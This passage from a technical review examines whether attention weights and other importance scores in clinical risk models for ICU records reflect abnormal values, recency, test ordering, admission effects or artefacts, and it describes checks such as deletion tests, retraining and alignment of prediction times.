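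As one remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the model with a penalty for high importance on normal values. The scores would then agree better with reference ranges, but because training had rewarded that agreement, it would no longer be evidence that the model had learned anything about abnormal results.

### Averages over many patients

Results from larger samples are less clear. In the comparison with the SOFA organ failure scale mentioned in the first section, attention weights identified severe readings only slightly better than chance. Oded and Shahar's results seem to give more support to the idea that scores rise with abnormal values, but they use a different kind of score.

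Their model predicts complications in diabetic patients from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay. Software first converts the measurements into named states and trends, such as low albumin or falling glucose. A post-hoc method then multiplies the activity of the network's internal features by the gradient of the predicted risk and adds up the products for each state or trend. The sign of each sum shows whether that state or trend raises or lowers the predicted risk.

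Severely low albumin had the largest positive score for death when scores were averaged over 300 test patients. Albumin is a blood protein that often falls in serious illness. Raised liver enzymes and rising bicarbonate had the next largest scores. Falling AST, a liver enzyme, and treatment with long-acting insulin had negative scores.

One label per result isn't always enough. For example, a patient's AST, a liver enzyme, can be far above the reference range but falling quickly. The method can then assign a positive score to the high level and a negative score to the fall. A comparison based only on |z| would miss the fall and its negative score.

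The names also make the findings look more medical than the evidence warrants. Every input has a clinical name before it enters the model, so any input at the top of the list will read like a clinical reason. Severely low albumin can appear only if someone measured albumin, so showing that the low value matters requires comparing its score with that of a normal albumin result, not with that of an unrelated state. Oded and Shahar call the analysis exploratory and say that the scores describe the fitted model rather than the patient's physiology.

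### Scores that grow with the measured value

For fixed weights, RETAIN's contributions grow with a measured value's distance from the average, |z|. Post-hoc methods that multiply each input by its gradient have the same property if the gradient stays constant. The scores then rise with |z| even if an extra unit of lactate changes the model's output by the same amount at every lactate level.

In a linear model, such a score correctly reflects that an extreme value moves the output further from where an average value would leave it. But scores rise with abnormality partly because the calculation multiplies by the standardised value, so the rise doesn't show that the model has learned to give abnormal results extra weight. To check, an analyst can divide each score by the standardised value. If the remaining factor is level across the bins, multiplication explains the whole pattern. The analyst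 needs to leave out results very close to the average, because dividing by a number near zero produces huge values.

This problem affects I-STraTS less. It passes each value through a small network whose internal units level off for large inputs, so a lactate of 12 doesn't necessarily have twice the effect of a lactate of 6. Its contributions can also change direction with the value. Attention weights don't contain the value as a factor, so any rise in them with abnormality must come from what the network learned or from other events.

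Retraining on shuffled outcomes, the check used above for recency, also works for abnormal values. If the scaled scores still rise with |z| after retraining, the scoring method accounts for the rise.

### Rarely measured signals

In these four cases, GARLIC again tends to give rarely measured signals high scores per observation. In the two patients with the outcome, the highly scored observations often coincided with a jump in predicted risk, so they may actually have affected the model's predictions.

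But their high scores have a simpler explanation. When Wang and colleagues added up the scores for each signal, the totals differed by only about 5% to 10%. If two signals have nearly equal totals, the one with fewer readings must have a higher average score per reading. A signal measured twice would average about ten times as much per reading as one measured twenty times, whatever the values of the readings.

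High scores on rarely measured signals can look like an effect of abnormality because these signals are mostly laboratory tests that doctors order when they suspect a problem. If all events were pooled, many abnormal values would then have high scores, even if the score of a lactate measurement didn't depend on its result.

Comparing lactates only with lactates removes this effect but leaves another in the opposite direction. In the earlier GARLIC example, a patient's two lactates each scored 0.12. If a sicker patient had eight, each would score 0.03, because there is less importance left to divide and more results share it. If the sicker patient's lactates are also more abnormal, abnormal lactates will appear to matter less. The regression corrects for this with separate intercepts for each patient and variable.

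### What the order reveals

The decision to order a test can predict the outcome without the result, as Nie and colleagues showed with their grid of ones and zeros and Agniel and colleagues showed with their survival figures. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that, in some cases, the hour of the day at which staff order a test predicts death better than the result does.

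The largest demonstration uses billing data from 42.9 million hospital admissions. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues trained models using only demographics, information available at admission and first-day charges. Charges show what staff ordered and did, but don't include laboratory results. The models reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, which Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe as close to the published results of models that use the full record.

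This is limited evidence about laboratory tests because first-day charges also include treatments, and a charge for mechanical ventilation reveals a great deal about how sick the patient is. The published results also come from different patients, so the comparison can't show exactly how much accuracy the missing values would have added. It does show that a model can predict well largely from clinicians' decisions, which concerned the researchers, since a model that repeats what the staff already suspect adds little to their judgement.

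Test ordering can also affect the outcome label. Under Oded and Shahar's definition, staff must measure creatinine again before a patient can have a doubled value on record. A patient with frequent tests has more chances to meet the definition than an equally sick patient with few. A model may therefore link frequent testing to kidney complications partly because more testing detects more of them.

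The importance score of a lab test covers both the doctor's decision to order it and the result. Doctors tend to order lactate for patients with higher lactates, so a model that doesn't use the value could still produce a chart with high scores on high lactates.

Comparing results of the same test partly separates the effect of the value from the effect of the decision to order the test, because every lactate in the comparison was ordered. Still, a repeat after one hour suggests more concern than a repeat after a day, and high results prompt quick repeats. This is another reason to include the time since the previous lactate and the clock time in the regression.

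The analyst can also change the value and keep the test order, as in the I-STraTS example where a lactate of 4.8 became 1.0, and this works for other models too. If the score hardly moves, it depends mostly on the presence of the test, whereas a sharp fall means the value matters. Small changes in value are safer than large ones because they are less likely to produce an unusual record. A patient with a lactate of 1.0, for example, would probably have had different blood gases and fewer repeat tests.

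Another check is to train a second model on data that keeps the time and name of every test but leaves out all the measured values. The analyst then compares this model's importance scores with the values left out. If events with abnormal values still get higher scores, the pattern of which tests were ordered and when is enough on its own to produce the relation.

### Surprise as another measure of importance

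A result can matter because nobody expected it, even if it lies inside the reference range. Burkhart and colleagues' score measures this directly. They trained a language model to predict the next entry in a hospital record from everything before it, and they define the surprise of an event as

I(event) = −log₂ p(event | record so far)

Surprise is measured in bits. An event that the model gave a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and an event with a probability of 1 in 64 has a surprise of 6 bits. The formula doesn't include an outcome, so surprise measures how unexpected an event is given the record, not how much it affects any risk estimate.

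The model has 67 million parameters and was trained on data from patients at the Boston hospital in MIMIC-IV. Each laboratory result enters as two tokens, the name of the test and the decile of its value. The surprise of several tokens is the sum of their surprises, so the score can be split between the test order and the result, which few other importance scores separate as neatly. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1/8 to a lactate test coming next and, given that test, a probability of 1/2 to a top-decile value. The order then has 3 bits of surprise and the result has 1.

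A lab result can be surprising without being abnormal, and vice versa. Deciles contain equal numbers of results by design, so without context a value in any decile has a probability of 1/10, or 3.3 bits of surprise. Only the rest of the patient's record can make a top-decile value more or less surprising than a middle one.

Burkhart and colleagues report that their method flags some values within the normal range. Their example is a blood pressure of 118/86, which a rule based on reference ranges would not flag. This reading is unremarkable in most patients, but it could be alarming after a rapid drop in someone being treated for a stroke, because doctors often want the pressure to come down slowly.

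The method also missed results that a doctor would want to see. One man of about 60 had leukaemia and a heart attack. The model flagged his low lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. It did not flag his neutrophils, another type, which were in the lowest decile, or his troponin, a marker of heart damage, which was in the top decile.

His record may explain why. In the part that Burkhart and colleagues print, all five troponin results are in the top decile and all four neutrophil results are in the lowest. After the first few extreme results, another is expected, so a dangerous result can come with almost no surprise because the danger is already on record. This doesn't fully explain why the first results weren't flagged, although other extreme values came just before them.

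Surprising events can also reflect what staff did or recorded more than the patient's physical condition. Staff assessed a woman with sepsis, who later died, for delirium just after recording that she was close to a coma. The model flagged the assessment because staff would normally wait in that situation. In another patient, it flagged scores for the risk of pressure sores that seemed implausibly high and may have been recording errors. Burkhart and colleagues can't yet separate such errors from real changes automatically.

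### Removing surprising and unsurprising events

Burkhart and colleagues tested whether surprising events are more useful for prediction. From the first 24 hours of records for patients who entered the ICU within a day of admission, they removed the most surprising events, the least surprising events or a random selection. They used a fixed language model to turn each shortened record into a list of 1,024 numbers, and trained a new logistic regression on these lists for each version. The table shows the AUROC for death in hospital and for a stay of at least seven days, in Boston and at the University of Chicago's hospitals.

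| Events removed | Death, Boston | Death, Chicago | Long stay, Boston | Long stay, Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.869 | 0.839 | 0.740 | 0.661 |
| 20% most surprising | 0.848 | 0.814 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| 20% at random | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| 20% least surprising | 0.866 | 0.834 | 0.732 | 0.667 |
| 40% most surprising | 0.823 | 0.818 | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| 40% at random | 0.861 | 0.835 | 0.727 | 0.674 |
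| 40% least surprising | 0.859 | 0.829 | 0.724 | 0.664 |

Removing the most surprising events did the most harm in every column. In Boston, the loss for predicting death at 40% removal was 0.046, against 0.008 for random removal. Burkhart and colleagues conclude that the least surprising events can be safely dropped. This holds for predicting death, but dropping the same number at random was just as safe. The score therefore seems to rank some useful events at the top, but the events it ranks lowest seem no more dispensable than average.

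Even the result for the most surprising events needs a further check, because events differ in size. The study counts everything that arrives at the same time as one event, whether it is a panel of fifteen laboratory results or a single temperature reading. Surprise is summed over tokens, so large panels tend to have the highest totals, and removing the top 40% of events probably removed much more than 40% of the data. A fairer comparison would remove random events containing the same number of tokens, or rank events by average surprise per token.

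Burkhart and colleagues found that surprise explained 99.7% of the variation in how far an event moved the model's internal summary of the patient, when they added up the movements caused by each token. This high figure is also due to the size of events, because both quantities are sums over the same tokens and so grow with the length of the event. For single tokens, surprise explained only 21% of the variation.

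Patients who had a larger number of highly surprising events on the first day were more likely to die. With the other counts of surprising tokens and events held fixed, each additional event in the top 1% for surprise multiplied the odds of death by about 1.3 in Boston and 1.6 in Chicago. But sicker patients have more events of every kind, so this count could rise with severity even if surprise carried no information. Dividing the count by the total number of events would help show whether surprise matters separately.

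The printed bit values also look too large. Burkhart and colleagues report an average of about 21 bits per token, but guessing evenly among the 208 tokens in their vocabulary would average 7.7 bits, and a trained model should average less. If the values are only on the wrong scale, the ranking of events and the removal results still hold, but anyone who reuses the method should check the calculation first.

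Surprise can still be a useful extra column in the table of events. If attention weights rise with surprise but not with |z|, that would suggest the model responds to change in the patient rather than to extreme values. The two measures should differ on results like the first patient's creatinine of 1.2, which is unremarkable for the hospital but unexpected in someone who had 0.6 at admission.

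## High scores at ICU admission

Some models give their highest importance scores to the first hours or days of an ICU stay. This may be because the first results show how sick the patient was on arrival. The scores may also be high because staff order the most tests then, many outcomes follow soon afterwards, and few records extend to a tenth day.

### Early attention in three daily models

Kaji and colleagues reported an early peak in scores across a whole test set. They used 56,841 ICU stays of at least two days, cut off longer stays after 14 days, and trained a separate model for each of three daily outcomes. A day counted as sepsis if a patient with a billing code for infection met two of four criteria, such as a heart rate above 90. It counted as a heart attack if troponin was high in a patient without chronic kidney disease, and as vancomycin use if the patient received any dose of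 that antibiotic.

| Outcome | AUROC, same day | AUROC, next day |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.952 | 0.876 |
| Heart attack | 0.834 | 0.823 |
| Vancomycin | 0.904 | 0.833 |

Only the next-day figures measure real prediction. The same-day sepsis model, for instance, receives the heart rate and temperature that define the outcome. Even the next-day heart attack figure overstates how well the model would work in practice, since only 2% of the days it flagged were heart attack days.

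Kaji and colleagues averaged the attention maps over patients, and then over variables, to get one number per day. For all three outcomes, the early days had the most attention. The first day stood out in the vancomycin model, which they attribute to how doctors prescribe the drug, since a very sick patient who gets it on the first day will probably keep getting it. Attention in the heart attack model varied more over the stay, which they attribute to troponin rarely staying high for more than a few days.

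The vancomycin explanation is plausible but incomplete, because Kaji and colleagues removed vancomycin from that model's inputs. The model could infer a first dose only indirectly, for example from other antibiotics. If it did, the early peak should be sharper for antibiotics than for sodium, a difference that an average over all variables can't show.

Treatments stand out in the maps for individual patients. In a patient with a heart attack, nitroglycerin, a drug for chest pain, stood out on the day of the attack. The antibiotic ceftriaxone stood out in a patient with sepsis, and another antibiotic and a drug that raises blood pressure stood out in a patient who later needed vancomycin. Kaji and colleagues conclude that their models readily make use of clinicians' decisions. Treatment for the illness that led to ICU admission usually starts on the first day, so it may account for part of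 the early peak. Averaging the maps separately for drugs and for measurements would show how much.

### A survivor whose fifth hour kept the attention

*DeepSOFA* describes a patient who spent 12 hours in the ICU and survived. The model's attention settled on the fifth hour after admission and stayed there for the remaining seven as the prediction time advanced. The developers attribute the prediction of survival to a fall in creatinine and a rise in urine output and consciousness.

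Neither recency nor a preference for the first entry can explain this pattern, because the attention was on the fifth hour, seven hours before the end. But this is one example patient, and the network is recurrent, so its state at hour five also contains information from the previous four hours.

The developers also gave the model a clinically normal value for each test until the first result was available. When that result arrives a few hours into the stay, the switch from an assumed value to a measured one can look like a change in the patient. An analyst should therefore check that an early "change" lies between two actual measurements.

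Another chart in the same paper follows a 25-year-old woman who died after 112 hours. It shows only the weight each hour had when its data arrived, and the developers note changes in attention at the beginning and end of her stay. Some of the early attention is unavoidable because the first hour initially has no other hours to share the weight with, so its weight must be 1. Scaling the weights against equal shares removes this effect.

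### How sick patients are on arrival

High importance scores for first-day results can be accurate. Kerckhoffs, Brinkman and colleagues (2020), in *The performance of acute versus antecedent patient characteristics for 1-year mortality prediction*, analysed 400,248 admissions to Dutch ICUs. The reason for admission and measurements from the first 24 hours were enough to predict death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.88.

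This information loses much of its predictive value in longer stays. Among patients who stayed at least a week, its AUROC was 0.64, slightly below the 0.66 for age, sex and chronic illnesses. Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Defining persistent critical illness based on growth trajectories in patients with sepsis*, found a similar decline in 22,868 American patients. The AUROC of first-day measurements fell from 0.764 at the start to 0.596 among patients still in hospital on day 21. Part of the decline may come from selection, since patients who stay for weeks are probably more alike than a group that includes those who die or recover within days.

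An analyst can check whether the scores reflect baseline severity by comparing predictions made on the first and seventh days of long stays. If they do, first-day laboratory results should lose much of their scaled score by day seven, while chronic diagnoses should keep more of theirs. If first-day results score just as highly on day seven, the analyst should look for another cause.

Long-stay patients, however, made up only 7.8% of the Dutch admissions, and 26.8% of them died in hospital, compared with 11.5% of all patients. A finding in this group may therefore not hold for other patients.

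### Tests and outcomes in the first days

*A descriptive study of routine laboratory testing in intensive care unit* (Allyn, Devineau and colleagues, 2022) counted tests in 138,734 American ICU stays. Patients averaged 2.67 chemistry tests on the day of admission and 1.13 the next day. If every chemistry test had the same weight, the day of admission would have 70% of the total weight for the two days.

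The mix of tests also changes. According to *Using information theory to identify redundancy in common laboratory tests*, 27,549 ICU admissions in MIMIC-II had a result for hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood) on the first day and 12,913 on the third. For lactate, the number fell from 11,423 to 2,861. A model that gives lactate high scores whenever it is measured would therefore tend to produce an early peak.

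To correct for both, the analyst can keep equal numbers of randomly chosen events of each variable from each day and recompute the scores. Allyn and colleagues found that all the chemistry results they studied except urea moved towards normal during the stay, so early results are still more likely to be abnormal. The comparison should therefore pair results of the same test with similar values.

Kaji and colleagues' models use one value per variable per day, so the burst of tests at admission can't add entries. It can still make the first day's values more informative, because fewer of them are medians filled in for missing results.

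Outcomes also cluster early. In Kaji and colleagues' data, 66.4% of the heart attack days fell between day 0 and day 2. *Long-term outcome of prolonged critical illness* reports that most ICU deaths occur in the first two to three days, and in the Dutch figures about 59% of ICU deaths occurred in stays shorter than two days. Kaji and colleagues' models use one set of weights for all of a stay's daily predictions, so training improves those predictions most by giving high weights to the days with the most outcomes. The early peak would then reflect when outcomes happen rather than any special role for admission.

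Kaji and colleagues write that models that had learned only the distribution of outcomes by day would be expected to rely on first-day data. They argue that their models learned more than that, because the distribution differs somewhat between the training and test data. This is weak evidence, because the test patients are a random fifth of the total, so the two distributions should be very similar.

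An analyst can directly measure how well timing alone predicts the outcome by computing the AUROC of a model that receives only the day number. The analyst can also compare patients whose first outcome came in the first three days with those whose first outcome came after a week. If the peak in importance scores comes later in the second group, admission doesn't explain it.

### Short stays filled out with zeros

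Most ICU stays are much shorter than 14 days. In the Dutch registry, only 16% of stays of at least two days lasted 14 days or more. If the Boston stays were similar, more than four-fifths of Kaji and colleagues' records would end in zeros.

Kaji and colleagues don't report how this affects their averages, but the published design suggests that it tilts them towards the first days. A weight on an empty day multiplies a zero and has no effect on the prediction, so training may shift weight to the early days, which nearly every patient has.

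Averaging can produce the same tilt even if the model treats all real days alike. An invented example has three stays of 2, 4 and 14 days, and a model that divides its weight equally among the real days and gives the empty days none.

| Average weight | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over all three stays | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Over stays that reached the day | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
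| Over stays that reached the day, each weight multiplied by the length of stay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row falls steeply even though no stay has more weight on its early days. The second row leaves out the empty days, but that isn't enough to correct the pattern, because longer stays divide the same total weight among more days. Only the last row shows that the weights within each stay are equal. Kaji and colleagues' models give empty days some weight, so the analyst would first rescale the weights of the real days to sum to one.

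Restricting the average to stays that fill all 14 days removes the padding zeros from the maps but not their effect on training, so the analyst should also retrain the model on those stays alone. Another option is to retrain with the zeros placed before each stay instead of after it. Every record then has data in the last position but few have data in the first, so a peak caused by padding should move to the end.

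### Attention on the first token

Transformers can also favour the start of a record because of its position. In those trained on text, the attention sink usually falls on the first token, whatever that token is. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the attention heads of LLaMA and other widely used language models. According to the survey, a token with high attention must also contribute little to the meaning or the task to count as a sink.

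One explanation is that in models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can then attend to the first one, which takes in nothing from the others. This makes the first token a convenient place for attention that isn't useful elsewhere. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they keep the tokens' vectors from mixing too much, and that they grow stronger in larger models and with longer training texts. Hospital models are often small, so their sinks may be weaker.

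The cause of the sink also differs between model designs. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to three interacting parts of the network, including how the first layer processes a token's position. Disrupting any of the three weakened, removed or moved the sink. Other architectures reportedly have little or no sink, so an analyst can't assume that a hospital model has one.

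No published study seems to measure attention sinks in models of structured hospital records. The closest work on irregularly timed data is *FLUID* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2026), which lists sinks as a shared weakness of transformers for such data and adds a gate meant to prevent them.

Basu (2026), *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, is the closest medical study. Six language models answered clinicians' questions about long patient records. They were right 59.5% of the time when the answer lay 20–30% of the way through the record, and 37.6% when it lay 70–80% of the way through. Basu attributes this to attention favouring both ends of the record. The evidence for this is thin, since accuracy averaged 43.2% when the answer was in the middle of the record and 45.2% when it was elsewhere. The study also did not measure attention, so it doesn't show whether the models had attention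 sinks.

LabTOP is an obvious candidate for a test because it uses the GPT-2 architecture. An attention sink would probably fall on whatever comes first in the record, such as the patient's age and sex. If the record instead opens with the first event in the ICU, the sink would make admission look important.

To test whether the admission event scores high because of its position, the analyst can add a neutral marker at the start of every record and retrain the model. If attention moves from the event to the marker and accuracy stays the same, position explains the high score. The marker must be close to the start. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token in the second position became the attention sink during training, but when the token was placed at about the sixteenth position or later, the sink returned to the first token. Two laboratory results in LabTOP's format take up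 more than 16 tokens, so a marker placed after them would probably be too late.

A quicker check, which needs no retraining, is to replace the first event with an ordinary heart rate reading and see whether the attention on that position changes. If the attention barely changes, the content of the admission event had little to do with its score.

Common definitions of a sink may not suit hospital records. The survey mentions a threshold of 1,000 times the average attention. In a record of 401 tokens, a token that receives all the attention has only 401 times the average, so no token could meet this threshold.

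### When admission and recency coincide

Many models make every prediction at the same hour of the stay. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) uses data from the first 48 hours in the ICU to predict death. *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* highlights the events behind a prediction made 24 hours after admission.

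Let a be the hours from admission to an event, h the hours from the event to the prediction, and T the hour of the prediction. Then

a + h = T

If the prediction is made at T = 48 hours for every patient, the first six hours after admission are always 42 to 48 hours before the prediction. A peak there could mean that the model relies more on events near admission or on events of that age, and adding more patients doesn't separate the two explanations. A peak at the end is ambiguous in the same way, because it could come from recency or from something staff usually do late on the second day.

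Varying the prediction time helps, but a regression with a linear term for each of the two times, hours since admission and the event's age, still cannot separate their effects. Within one record, the two times add up to a constant, the time from admission to prediction, and the record's intercept absorbs it. A weight that falls by 10% with each hour of age is therefore the same as one that rises by 11% with each hour since admission, and the regression can estimate only the difference between the two slopes. But it can detect a peak confined to a few hours, so the analyst should sort both times into blocks, such as the first six hours after admission and the last six before the prediction.

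The analyst trains a model on records that end at different hours, computes scores for each patient at hours 24, 36 and 48, and plots them first against hours since admission and then against hours before the prediction. A peak caused by admission falls at the same position for all three prediction times in the first plot, while a peak caused by recency does so in the second.

Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, use "left alignment" for lining up records by an event such as admission, and "right alignment" for lining them up by the outcome. A problem with right alignment is that patients without the outcome have no outcome time, so researchers must choose a time for them. The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* describes three ways to do this: the same fraction of the stay as in a patient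 with sepsis, the same number of hours after admission, or a random time.

The choice of comparison times can create high scores at admission. If sepsis mostly begins within hours of arrival and the comparison times are random, the last 12 hours of data will often include the arrival tests for patients with sepsis but seldom for the others. The arrival tests would then help identify the sepsis group, whatever the results. Matching patients by hours since admission avoids this.

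Lauritsen and colleagues showed how much such choices matter by setting up the same Danish hospital data in four ways. One setup predicted sepsis from exactly 12 hours before onset, with random times for the other patients. It had the highest AUROC, 0.906, while the best models in the other three setups reached 0.75 to 0.78. But its Shapley values linked higher oxygen saturation to a higher risk of sepsis, which the other three setups did not. Lauritsen and colleagues call this link wrong and suspect the setup may have caused it.

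## Testing whether predictions depend on highly scored events

In a deletion test, the analyst removes the events with high importance scores and runs the same model again to see what it predicts without them. A chart of the scores doesn't show this.

Testing the invented six-event record this way requires a model output. Suppose the model multiplies each standardised value by a coefficient, which is 2.0 for lactate, 1.0 for creatinine, 0.5 for heart rate and 0.1 for potassium and sodium. It then takes the attention-weighted average of these products and subtracts 1. The output for the full record is 0.00, which corresponds to a risk of 0.50. The last column of the table gives the risk after deleting one event and rescaling the other weights to sum to one, as the softmax would.

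| Event | Attention weight | Coefficient × value | Contribution | Risk without the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, 2 hours old | 0.244 | 0.30 | +0.07 | 0.56 |
| Sodium, 1 hour old | 0.210 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Heart rate, 6 hours old | 0.200 | 0.50 | +0.10 | 0.53 |
| Potassium, 4 hours old | 0.164 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Lactate, 20 hours old | 0.134 | 6.00 | +0.80 | 0.32 |
| Creatinine, 18 hours old | 0.047 | 0.50 | +0.02 | 0.51 |

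Lactate ranks fifth by weight but supplies 80% of the weighted sum, and deleting it lowers the risk to 0.32. Deleting the later heart rate, which has the highest weight, changes the risk by only about a third as much. This deletion raises the risk, even though the heart rate's contribution was positive, because part of the freed weight shifts to lactate. For the same reason, deleting sodium, which contributes almost nothing, changes the risk slightly more than deleting the heart rate does.

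If the analyst keeps the other weights fixed instead of rescaling them, deleting the later heart rate lowers the predicted risk to 0.48. Anyone reporting a deletion test should therefore say whether the model recomputed its weights. Recomputing them is closer to how the model would treat a patient with no recorded heart rate.

### Different attention, same prediction

Much of the argument about whether attention explains predictions comes from research on text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) asked whether a model's prediction would have changed if it had attended to different words. They trained bidirectional LSTMs, then changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 in the classification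 tasks.

"Attention is not Explanation" often found alternative attention weights that differed greatly from the model's own but barely changed its prediction. In one negative film review, the model attended most to the word "waste". The alternative weights put the attention on "was", and the prediction was 0.01 with either set of weights.

This is also possible in the six-event record, where weights of 0.17 for lactate and 0.83 for sodium still give a risk of 0.50. But none of the other products exceeds 0.50, so any weights that keep the risk at 0.50 must give lactate at least 0.09. Two very different charts can therefore both depend on the same event.

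Jain and Wallace also left out one word at a time and compared the change in the prediction with the word's attention weight. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across tasks. It was much higher in networks that don't mix information between words before the attention step, which suggests that the mixing causes much of the weak correlation. Recurrent models of hospital data mix information between events in the same way.

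In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the alternative weights were artificial, because Jain and Wallace chose them separately for each text, whereas a network computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false. In a text of 179 words, many different weightings will produce the same single-number output.

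To make a fairer comparison, they trained a second network to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded, although the attention weights changed less than in the original experiment. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes every word separately. Weights that capture which words matter should help this network too.

One task was to recognise from MIMIC-III discharge summaries whether a patient had diabetes. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are correct. The simple network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.753 with the original network's weights and 0.503 with the imitator's. In a task on types of anaemia, however, it scored about the same with the imitator's weights (0.932) as with the original network's (0.931).

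The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights. They also found that changing the attention changed the predictions for patients with diabetes, perhaps because a few words are enough to identify the diagnosis. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that alternative weights exist and conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

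Their easiest check is to retrain the model with all attention weights equal. If equal weights work as well as learned ones, the learned weights can't explain much. With equal weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. Rosnati and Fortuin's sepsis model comes close to failing this check, because it did about as well without its time weights.

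### Attention over clinical notes

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on hospital notes. They predicted readmission, death within a year and 25 types of illness in MIMIC-III, and complications of hip and knee surgery at another Boston hospital. Attention improved accuracy. For death within a year, it raised the AUROC of an LSTM from 0.74 to 0.83, although logistic regression on the words in the notes reached 0.82.

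The weights were still poor explanations by the earlier standards. Their rank correlation with gradient scores averaged between 0.24 and 0.49 in the LSTMs, and most predictions stayed the same under different weights. For one patient, a very different set of weights changed the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

The researchers also replaced the learned weights with weights from a simple rule: they took the absolute value of each word's coefficient in the logistic regression and applied a softmax. Using these weights in the trained network lowered the AUROC for death within a year from 0.83 to 0.80, while training a network with them from the start gave 0.82. The area under the precision-recall curve fell more, from 0.47 to 0.41 and 0.42 respectively, so the learned weights did help with this task.

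This swap would suit event records well. An analyst could replace a model's attention with weights that depend only on each event's age, such as a softmax of −0.1 times the age in hours, and retrain the rest of the network. If accuracy stays the same, the model didn't need any other information in its learned weights. However, results from notes don't transfer directly to events, because words have no measured values and the most informative words in a note may state a diagnosis outright.

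### A stroke model with late and abnormal highlights

Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*, reach a more favourable conclusion about attention. They used the first 24 hours of ICU data to predict death two to seven days later in patients with bleeding in the brain. Their transformer receives seven vital signs for each hour and 196 other entries, such as age, chronic illnesses and the highest and lowest laboratory values. Only 14% of the 2,089 ICU stays ended in death, so they dropped most of the survivors, leaving 614 stays, half of which ended in death.

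They measured faithfulness in two ways. For Fidelity+, they replaced the most important inputs with random values and recorded how much the AUROC fell. A larger fall is better. For Fidelity−, they replaced the least important inputs, and a smaller fall is better.

| Model | Importance score | AUROC lost, most important inputs replaced | AUROC lost, least important inputs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
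| Logistic regression | Size of coefficient | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Logistic regression | Shapley value | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| LSTM | Shapley value | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Transformer | Attention weight | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The transformer's AUROC was 0.85 with intact data, so a loss of 0.36 leaves it at chance. Its attention weights clearly identify inputs that matter. But Feng and colleagues base their claim that attention beats Shapley values on a comparison between the transformer's attention and the Shapley values of the other two models. A model that is very sensitive to random values will show a large fall whatever the scoring method. When both methods were applied to the transformer, Shapley values were better at identifying the inputs its predictions depended on, with a loss of 0.40 against 0.36 for attention, while attention was slightly better at identifying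 inputs that didn't matter.

The study also includes a chart for one patient who died. Among the 20 inputs with the most attention, the vital signs mostly came from late in the day, and Feng and colleagues describe all the highlighted values as outside the normal distribution. They take this as a sign that the patient was deteriorating. This pattern makes a chart look right to a clinician, and here a deletion test supports the scores. But the researchers didn't try removing the latest and most abnormal values instead, so the test can't show whether attention did better than a list of those values would have.

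### What to put in place of a deleted event

If a model reads a list of events, researchers can delete one and run the model again. A grid needs a value in every cell, so they have to replace the value instead, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. Feng and colleagues scaled all inputs to lie between 0 and 1. If they drew their random replacements from that whole range, many would be extreme, and a model's prediction might change more because of the extreme value than because the original was removed.

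In the six-event record, replacing the later heart rate with an average value leaves the risk at 0.50, but deleting it raises the risk to 0.56. For lactate, the two procedures give similar risks, 0.31 with an average value and 0.32 after deletion. Replacement preserves the fact that someone ordered the test, so comparing the two procedures can help separate the effect of ordering the test from the effect of its result.

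*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* compares scoring methods under three rules for altering events. The first deletes the event, the second replaces its value with the variable's median, and the third replaces it with the patient's own nearest value of the same variable. The researchers prefer the third rule because it produces the most realistic records. But if a patient's lactate stays at 6 all day, replacing one reading with its neighbour barely changes the prediction, even if the model depends heavily on lactate. The rule therefore favours scores that highlight sudden changes over scores that highlight persistently abnormal values.

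Correlated readings also caused problems in older tests. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) studied a recurrent network that predicts death from 48 hourly steps of MIMIC-III data. If one heart rate is removed, the next one still gives roughly the same information. Tests usually handled this by overwriting the highly scored reading and every later reading of that variable with the last value before it.

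With this remedy, removing a reading at hour 5 overwrites 44 hourly cells, while removing one at hour 47 overwrites two. A scoring method that highlights early hours will therefore appear more faithful, because removing the events it highlights does more damage. Leung and colleagues added a rule that stops overwriting once the value has changed by more than one standard deviation, and another that also fixes the total number of overwritten cells.

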